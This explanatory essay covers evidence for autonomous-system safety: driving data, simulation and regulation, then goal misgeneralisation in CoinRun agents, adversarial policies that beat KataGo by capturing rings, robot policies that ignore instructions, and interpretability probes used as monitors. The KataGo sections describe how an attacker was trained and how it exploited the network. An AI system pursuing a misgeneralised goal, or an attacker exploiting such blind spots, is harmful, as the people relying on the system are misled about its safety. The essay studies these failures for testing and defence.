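In January 2026 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, estimated that safe unsupervised driving would require roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla customers' combined mileage with its supervised driving software passed 10 billion in May, but the software in their cars still required an attentive driver.

Musk's figure could refer to all the miles the fleet has driven or only to the recordings Tesla trains on, which are probably a small part of the total because most driving is uneventful. Either way, it concerns the data needed for learning. Kalra and Paddock calculated a similar figure, 11 billion miles, but for the driving needed as evidence about a finished system. In a 2016 plan for Tesla, Musk gave a separate estimate of the miles needed as evidence, about 6 billion for approval by regulators worldwide.

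Supervised miles are good for training because they contain many odd situations and each takeover marks a possible mistake. But they are poor evidence about driving without supervision, because they measure the software and the driver together. If the software alone would cause a serious crash once every million miles and the driver prevents 99 out of 100, there will be one recorded crash per 100 million miles, and the software will look a hundred times safer than it is. A developer can examine each takeover and estimate what would have happened without it, but the result depends on those estimates. The driver's contribution also varies because, as IIHS notes, supervising is monotonous and attention fades.

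Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and its total mileage by June 2026 was less than 3% of Tesla's 10 billion miles, so mileage alone doesn't decide when a company can remove the driver. In January 2026, Tesla's robotaxi service began carrying some passengers in Austin without an employee in the car. IIHS says that companies other than Waymo do not volunteer their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out how often those companies' driverless cars crash per mile.

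### Simulating rare crashes

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, including simulation. Most of a road test is wasted on miles where nothing happens, and a simulator can skip them. The crash rate is a sum over dangerous situations,

crashes per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …,

where f is how often a situation arises per mile and p is the chance that the car crashes when it does. Road data supply f, and the simulator supplies p.

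Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles, and the car hits one in a thousand such pedestrians. The car then has one of these collisions every 100 million miles on average. Estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 collisions, which would require 9.6 billion miles on the road or about 96,000 runs of the same scene in a simulator.

Testers can reduce the number of runs further with importance sampling, which means simulating the worst cases more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If one pedestrian in 50 sprints, and the car hits only sprinters, the testers can simulate only sprinters and count each collision as one-fiftieth of a collision. The car then hits one simulated pedestrian in 20, so the testers need about 1,900 runs to observe 96 collisions.

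These savings depend on assumptions that can't be checked in simulation. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the road data suggest, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. The simulated people and drivers must react like real ones, and the simulated sensor data must cause the same errors in the network as real sensor data would. The testers must also know which situations are dangerous. If the car sometimes fails to detect people who walk slowly, a test with only running pedestrians won't reveal it.

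Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which driving records can't yet provide. But all the scenes came from human mistakes, so the test can't reveal mistakes that only the software makes.

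### What regulators ask for

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021. The reports are hard to interpret without mileage. Infobae counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but the reports include very light contacts. In 41% of the reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. David Harkey, president of IIHS, considers the present system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

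Crash reports are available only after cars are on the road, so developers decide whether to deploy them using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo's safety case covers the vehicle, its driving behaviour and how the company runs the service, and it sets criteria that each new version must meet. The UN rules on automated driving drawn up for adoption in 2026 follow the same approach, with audits of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use. Neither the American duty to report crashes nor the UN approach requires a driving policy whose reasons for acting a person can read.

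A safety case also has to cover the people who help the car. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The cause was easy to find because the question and answer were on record.

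Investigators can often reconstruct what a car did even when its software made the decision. In May 2026 a police officer directing traffic by hand waved a Waymo to a stop. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision. According to AutoSpies, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the fault and had already updated their software. The explanation was detailed enough to guide a repair, and nobody had to interpret the neural network's internal workings to find it. Waymo can't tell from this explanation whether the car would also fail to account for a crossing guard who disappears behind a bus, so it has to test that separately.

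## CoinRun and Go: policies that scored well and failed unexpectedly

Waymo could correct how its cars respond to police officers because a collision had revealed the fault. A policy can also have a fault that never lowers its score, because the situations that would expose it are missing from both training and testing. Researchers have found such faults in agents that play CoinRun, a simple video game, and in a program that plays Go better than any human.

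### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen before. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and other obstacles to collect a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few of them.

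In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, until the agents reliably reached the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible place in each level. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in a new situation but behaves as though it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. A household robot with a capability failure might fumble in an unfamiliar kitchen and stop. One that had learned the wrong goal could work quickly and skilfully but throw away things its owner wanted to keep.

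Even a test with moved coins can give a misleading score. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training collected 59.13% of the moved coins, but a program that moved and jumped to the right at random, without looking at the screen, collected 55.50%, because the coin was often in its way. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it had learned to look for coins. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed fewer coins than a policy that could not see the coin, so the coin probably had some influence on them, but not much.

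### Why more levels would not have helped

Let policy A be "go to the coin" and policy B be "go to the end of the level". In every training level they make the same moves and collect the same reward. If D is a record of any number of these levels, then D is equally likely under both policies, and Bayes' rule gives

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B).

The record does not change the odds between A and B, whether it covers a hundred levels or a hundred million. Which policy the network learns then depends on which is easier for the training method to find, and Langosco and colleagues think moving right is easier to learn than moving to the coin. The zero-failure bound doesn't distinguish between them either, because a perfect run of 3,000 ordinary levels shows only that the agent rarely fails at ordinary levels, which is true of both policies.

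A single level with the coin in the middle can distinguish a policy that seeks the coin from one that ignores it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to the coin wherever it was. If a policy that ignores the coin still picks up about 59% of the moved ones, as in the 2023 experiment, then ignoring it lowers the total reward by only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%. That was enough to change what the agents learned, although a developer watching the average score would hardly have noticed it.

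Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere.

Other tasks need more varied training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents still went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner. The agents still relied on location until that region was quite large, even though the cheese was by then often not in the corner itself.

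Sometimes the training data don't determine the right goal. In another set of mazes, researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Its training hadn't shown whether colour or shape mattered, and a person given the same examples might not have known either.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

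KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses both to explore possible continuations before each move. The network learned by playing against itself, and by 2022 its training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's response to any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

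The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers added a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then trained an attacker against this protected version, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness.

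In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but takes none of them. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

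The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He could win even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

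KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 article about the attacks. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it encounters too few to learn how they work, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. In nearly all self-play positions, a correct method of judging whether a group will survive gives the same answer as a method that fails on rings, so millions more games of the same kind would do little to correct the fault.

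### Repairs that stopped only the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings of stones to start 0.08% of its training games. The original attacker soon became almost ineffective, winning none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 search steps. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired network, it won 47% of games even when the network used 4,096 search steps, still by capturing rings.

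Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two alternatives. One was to alternate nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other was to replace the network's design, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. These are the win rates of attackers trained against each version:

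| Version attacked | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No repair, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| More ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

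The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the repairs. Every repaired version in the table still lost many games to a trick that an amateur can learn to avoid, but the repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, a new attacker won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. In certain positions, KataGo gives away two stones to set up a recapture that a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids. An attacker that exploited this won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed which version of the rule applied. The rule almost never matters, so self-play had done little to train the network to account for it.

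Moving 2% of the coins largely fixed the CoinRun agents because there was one simple thing to learn, that the coin can be anywhere. Rings in Go come in a huge number of varieties, differing in size, in what they enclose, and in how many empty points each group has left. A network trained on some of them may have learned the general principle or only how to handle similar rings. Both would do equally well against the old attacker, so the repair data has the same problem as the original training data.

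Later work has reduced the weakness, but there is no good evidence that it is gone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mixed transformer layers with conventional ones, which reduced the attack's measured success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games from the original attack. But both networks in the comparison had learned from human games, and nobody trained a new attacker against them. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026 and a total of more than 95 million training games. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, KataGo has also released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often. No published test appears to have set a newly trained attacker against these networks. Their greater strength in ordinary games isn't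 evidence that they would withstand such an attacker, since KataGo was already superhuman when the weakness was discovered.

### Poor testing or poor transparency?

Both cases could be seen as failures of testing. Testers who thought to move the coin would have found the problem within a few levels, and the Go attacker found the rings by playing, without information about KataGo's internal workings. Perhaps developers need more imaginative tests rather than networks they can interpret.

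This account of how the faults came to light is largely right, but the testers needed so much imagination because the policies were opaque. If the CoinRun policy had been an ordinary program, a reviewer could have looked for the lines that deal with the coin and found none. With a network, the tester has to guess what the policy might be using instead, such as the wall behind the coin, the right-hand side of the level, or the time since the level began. Ten suspected cues need only ten sets of tests, but it is much harder to find a cue that nobody suspects.

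Opacity was an even bigger problem after the repairs to KataGo. Nobody could tell by inspecting the repaired network whether it had learned about rings in general, so each time the researchers had to train another attacker to find out. Training the attacker that beat the network from the nine rounds took 26% as much computing as training the network itself. A failed attack would have proved little, since a better attacker might still have succeeded. A robotics company can't run this kind of test on real robots, because the attacker would need millions of practice runs.

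### What inspection found in a CoinRun network

A year before the coin experiment, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a CoinRun network that failed only about one level in 200. The network output a policy and an estimate of the chance of reaching the coin. Hilton and colleagues identified internal features that responded to particular objects, and measured how much each feature raised or lowered the estimate. One feature responded to coins and raised the estimate. At one moment the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin.

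The researchers had good evidence that some of their interpretations were correct. When they edited the network to remove the feature for circular saws, the share of levels in which a saw killed the character rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while deaths from other causes barely changed. When they instead made the saws invisible, the share rose to 32.2%, so the network must also have had ways of detecting saws that they hadn't found.

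When other researchers later moved the coin, the same network ran past it, although a reader of this analysis could easily have concluded that the agent was looking for it.

Hilton and colleagues had noticed the ambiguity that makes this possible. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. If the coin contributes c points and the wall w, training requires only that

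c + w = 2.

The network could add 1 point each for the coin and the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. Its estimates in the training levels would be the same in all three cases. An inspector can measure the points added for the coin (c) and the wall (w), but only for the images tested, and the network may respond differently to a coin without a wall beside it.

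Langosco and colleagues later separated the two in their own agents by comparing the estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. This inspection revealed the fault, but it required images with the coin away from the wall, and anyone who thinks to make those can simply run the agent and watch where it goes.

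The estimate was also a poor predictor of what the policy would do. It was highest just before the end wall, so an agent that acted on it would have stayed there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the estimate had come to depend on the wall, and neither depended on the coin.

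Wang and colleagues had a similar experience with Go when they compared KataGo's internal signals for two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The signals were fairly similar up to layer 25 of the network, but a few differed sharply at layer 26, and training on ring positions changed the same signals. This difference could help explain the fault, but it would have been hard to find without already knowing that rings mattered.

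Inspection might still have helped by suggesting what to test. Hilton and colleagues' list of features included long walls as well as coins, and a tester who read it could have thought to try levels where the two appear apart. But this may not work reliably. In the same study, two researchers judged that, on average, about 20% of a network's main features made sense when it was trained on 100 levels, and 84% when it was trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suggest that understandable features arise where the training data vary, though they consider this highly unproven. If they are right, inspection works least well on the aspects of a task that never varied in training, which is where faults like the one in CoinRun arise.

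### Robot arms that ignore their instructions

Robot models tended to ignore their instructions in LIBERO-Plus, and the likely cause resembles the fixed coin in CoinRun. In training, a scene with dirty plates may nearly always come with the instruction "clear the table", so the network can choose its movements from the image alone. *LangForce* (2026) measured how well a robot can do without instructions by training one version of a model on images and instructions and another on images alone. Over 24 simulated household tasks, the first succeeded in 47.8% of attempts and the second in 44.6%. The scenes and tasks in the test closely resembled those in training, so the image was usually enough to work out what to do.

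*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) explains why training does so little to prevent this. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The most that the instruction can improve the prediction of the action is

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who has seen the image, and H(ℓ | v, a) is what remains of it once they also know the action. If 99% of the recordings with dirty plates say "clear the table" and 1% say "wipe the table", H(ℓ | v) is 0.08 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction can therefore come within 0.08 bits of the best possible training loss, even though it gets every request to wipe the table wrong. *APT* (2026) derives the same bound and argues that training tends towards the policy that ignores language because it is simpler.

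The bound doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Ten times as many recordings in the same proportions leave it at 0.08 bits, but recording both instructions equally often with the same plates raises it to 1 bit. This is equivalent to moving the coin in CoinRun, and it requires people to demonstrate tasks that the scene doesn't suggest. Physical Intelligence ran a test of this kind on π0.7 by swapping the two bins.

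Other researchers try to weaken the link between image and action during training. *LA4VLA* (2026) warns that a policy can appear to follow language while internally depending mostly on vision. It first trains the robot on instructions and joint positions, without images.

Inspection has been more useful here than it was for CoinRun, though again only after a behavioural test had exposed the fault. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) set up scenes in which a familiar visual cue pointed to one task and the instruction to another, and policies that had learned the shortcut followed the cue. The researchers blocked the cue's influence inside the networks and found that, in the early layers, it pulls the choice of action towards the wrong task. In some models, but not all, the later layers bring the action back into line with the instruction. The researchers then used this finding to design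 a training method that increases the models' attention to language.

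## Reading a policy from the inside: Sokoban, chess and robot models

Inspecting the CoinRun network did not reveal that it would run past a moved coin, and with the robot arms, inspection helped only after a behavioural test had exposed the fault. Researchers have got further with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Good play therefore requires looking ahead, and the researchers wanted to know whether a network trained only by trial and error had learned to do so.

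The network's design is called DRC, and the copy that researchers have examined most closely has about 1.29 million parameters. It is recurrent, so part of its internal activity carries over from one move to the next. Unlike EfficientZero, it has no separate world model for trying out moves.

### Probes and causal interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity, while leaving the network itself unchanged. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to answer a question about each square of the board: will the agent push a box off this square later in the level, and if so, in which direction? In each of the network's three layers, the activity at a square is a list g of 32 numbers. For each possible answer k (up, down, left, right or never), the probe has its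 own list of 32 weights, w_k, and computes the score

w_k · g,

which is the sum of the 32 products. The answer with the highest score wins. A probe with only 160 weights can hardly solve the puzzle itself, so if it predicts the pushes well, the network has probably worked them out already. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board alone.

The right answer is "never" for about nine squares in ten, so a probe could be right most of the time without predicting any pushes. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted pushes that happen with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts. Perfect predictions score 1. In the middle layer, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. The probe given only the board scored 0.31 for pushes to the right and zero for the other three directions.

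Together, the predicted pushes form paths from boxes to targets, which Bush and colleagues regard as the agent's plan. The plan can change during a level. In one case, the path first followed a shorter route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, its plan became a better predictor of its later actions. They also tested whether the network stores the plan as a list of future moves. Probes for the move two steps ahead, three steps ahead and so on did little better than probes on the board, although they had 64 times as many weights. The network therefore seems to store the plan as directions tied to squares on the board, rather than as a list of moves.

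A probe can succeed even if the network makes no use of the information. To find out whether it does, researchers carry out a causal intervention: they change the internal activity and watch whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the activity at chosen squares, replacing g with g + w_k. Since

w_k · (g + w_k) = w_k · g + |w_k|²,

this always raises the score for answer k. They built levels with a short route and a long one, added "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they made random changes of about the same size.

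| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they are closer to 25 independent trials than to 200. The differences are still large enough to be convincing.

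### Prediction without control

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, applied similar probes to hard levels from a standard collection. Their best probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. They then intervened at individual moments in ordinary play, and measured how often the agent's action changed in the intended way:

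| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 0.86 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 0.72 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 0.54 | 4.6% |

The interventions give little support to the idea that the network chooses its moves by first choosing a box, although one might conclude this from the prediction scores alone.

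The figure for boxes is probably too low, because the agent tends to resist a push that would leave a box stuck. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. Once they stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

The probes also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step incurs a small penalty. During these circles its plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar moments in other levels. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The circles apparently give the network time to complete its plan before a push that it can't undo. An operator who saw a warehouse robot do this would probably report a malfunction.

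### From the plan to the weights

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the same network without probes. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the whole board with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. One of these is active on squares where a box will move right.

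They also traced how the network's weights produce the plan. Some filters respond to boxes and targets and mark the first squares of a path. Others extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles contribute negative values, which spread back along any path that runs into them and erase it. If there are two routes for the same box, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other. The researchers confirmed this by cutting the connections responsible in a level with two equally good routes, after which both routes stayed active.

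Directly changing these channels redirected boxes in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probes, and redirected the agent's own movements in 53.2%, compared with 20.7%. The probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

With an explanation this detailed, researchers can predict what the network will do in situations outside its training. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that stronger path-extending filters would keep longer paths stable. They multiplied those filters' weights by 1.4, which let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level.

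The researchers also found that the plan does not represent path length, although training had penalised every step. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes only because a shorter path connects the box to its target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. Shorter paths and earlier connections usually coincide, as the coin and the wall did in CoinRun, but here the researchers found the difference by reading the network and then confirmed it with a test. The shortcut is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that inspection can find one before it causes a failure.

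The same work shows that failing to find a mechanism can be weak evidence that it is absent. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network holds several plans at once and selects one. They found no such mechanism and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this way. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the same network with a different method, found competing routes active at the same time, and identified the weights that select between them.

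Of the 96 channels, 21 still have no label because the researchers could see no pattern in them. Erasing the memory of the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37, which include the 21 unlabelled ones, reduced it by 10.5%, so channels outside the plan also affect performance.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero, and new ones

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether it had still developed human chess concepts. They chose well over 100 concepts, from simple ones such as whether a player is in check to scores for king safety. For each concept, they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions, at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training.

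Probes could predict many concepts from the network's activity with high, though not perfect, accuracy. Probes on the board alone or on the untrained network did much worse. In many cases, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also worked out how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. After about 128,000 steps, these contributions were close to the piece values that beginners learn from books.

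These results are weaker evidence than the Sokoban interventions, since the probes show only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Probing for a list of human concepts also can't reveal other concepts that the network uses. When the researchers extracted patterns from the later layers without such a list, most of the patterns remained unexplained.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people don't have. Before each move, AlphaZero compares possible continuations of the game. Let z⁺_t be the network's activity after t moves of the continuation it prefers, and z⁻_t its activity at the same point in one it rejects. The method looks for a list of weights v that satisfies

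v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t,

and, of all such lists, takes the one whose weights have the smallest total size. Most of the weights are then zero. The result is a candidate for something that the preferred continuation has more of throughout.

Schut and colleagues filtered out useless candidates in two steps. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate each candidate and tested it on other positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because these did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

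Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
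| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. All four were taught, so there is no untaught group for comparison, and they may partly have learned to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

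The grandmasters learned from examples and never received a description of any concept. The researchers did try to describe some concepts, including one that seems to involve provoking a small weakness near the opponent's king to make an unusual sacrifice possible later. They warn, however, that such descriptions may not fully capture the idea. This hardly matters to a chess player, but a safety engineer who has to decide whether a robot's concept of "fragile" includes eyeglasses needs something more definite than examples and a feeling of having understood them.

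### Heat maps and the Breakout tunnel

Saliency maps are a much quicker way to examine what a network is doing. A program blurs or recolours one part of the image at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. It then shows the parts with the largest effect as bright areas, which people commonly interpret as what the agent pays attention to.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested a well-known explanation of this kind. In the Atari game Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the top layers, and saliency maps can show a bright area around the tunnel. Many people have concluded that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

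If this explanation is right, the bright area should move when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this in a version of the game that let them rearrange the objects. They mirrored the wall left to right, then mirrored the ball and paddle too, and in another test shifted the bricks sideways. The pattern around the tunnel did not carry over to the mirrored positions. The general explanation was therefore wrong, although the agent may still aim at some tunnels. The test doesn't show what the agent was responding to.

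Few researchers had checked their explanations in this way. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about game-playing agents. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing those by changing the game. Another weakness is that blurring a patch produces an image the game could never show, so the network's reaction to it may be weak evidence about ordinary play.

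### Steering a robot with its own vocabulary

A household robot's network is thousands of times larger than the Sokoban one, but researchers have an advantage in studying it, because vision-language-action models start out as models that produce text and some of their internal parts still correspond to words. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used this correspondence in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*.

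Each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activity, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Häon and colleagues translated these lists into the words they make most likely. Over three quarters of the neurons had kept their links to language rather than switching to robot movements. The researchers then picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons whose words related to being fast or slow, and held those neurons' activity at a fixed level while the robot worked. This requires no retraining or new data.

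The researchers tested the intervention on OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, in ten simulated tasks with ten runs of each. The gripper moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" neurons switched on than with the "slow" ones. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.09 standard deviations, which is close to nothing and in the wrong direction, to 1.42, which is large. Neurons associated with "up" moved the gripper about 12 times as far when activated in the late layers as in the early ones.

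Häon and colleagues also steered a physical arm running a 3-billion-parameter version of π0. They fine-tuned the model on 75 recordings of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket at various heights and 120 recordings of it moving a toy seal at various speeds. The instructions in these recordings did not mention height or speed, so the model had to connect the movements with those words by itself.

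The simulated experiments are good evidence that the word-like neurons influence movement, but distance travelled doesn't show whether a robot did its task well or safely. A manufacturer that wants a slower robot can also reliably slow it by capping the speed of its motors. Steering through neurons would be more valuable for an idea like "careful", which no motor setting captures. But the manufacturer would again need trials to show that the neurons for "careful" make the robot careful around a toddler as well as around a toy seal.

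Work from 2026 has not removed these limits. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into many features, ideally with one meaning each. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that training one for each robot model gives every model its own set of features, so similar concepts are hard to compare across models. In October, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) still described the mechanisms inside these models as largely a black box and counted only a handful of studies of their internals. It applied causal interventions to the part of the network that generates movements to find out how two models use language there.

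### What a manufacturer could do with this

The most practical use of a probe is probably as a monitor. If it can read a robot's plan several seconds ahead, a program can stop the arm before it reaches for the wine glass. How well this works depends on how rare the danger is. Suppose the robot would break something at one table in a thousand, and the probe detects 90% of these cases but also raises a false alarm at 10% of the harmless tables. In 1,000 tables it will raise about 100 alarms, of which only about one will be real. This may be acceptable if each alarm only pauses the robot for two seconds, but not if somebody has to come and restart it.

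Inspection can also help an investigator, as the circling Sokoban agent shows, but it can't yet prove that a policy is free of a dangerous behaviour. A successful intervention shows that one feature affects what the agent does, while a claim of safety has to cover every feature in every situation the agent may meet. No published study appears to have used inspection to certify that a dangerous behaviour is absent. The 2026 papers on robot models are still about which features the models contain and how the models use their instructions.

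The amount of work needed to read a network is another obstacle. Researchers had to look through 96 channels by hand for a network that plays one puzzle, and OpenVLA has over 5,000 times as many parameters. Retraining may make part of that work out of date. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs of AlphaZero and found that, at one point in a standard opening, two of the networks gave a certain reply around 90% probability and the other two gave it less than 8%. The Sokoban results are more encouraging, since Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other networks, using a simple automatic method for labelling channels. Reading a second network of the same design may therefore take much less work than reading the first.

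In Littlewood's example of a complicated system with a simple backup, engineers needed only a hundredth of the trials because someone could prove the backup correct. A description that leaves 21 of 96 channels unexplained does not prove the policy correct, so a manufacturer would still have to run all the trials, although it could use the description to choose them better.

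## Describing an agent's behaviour in symbols people can read

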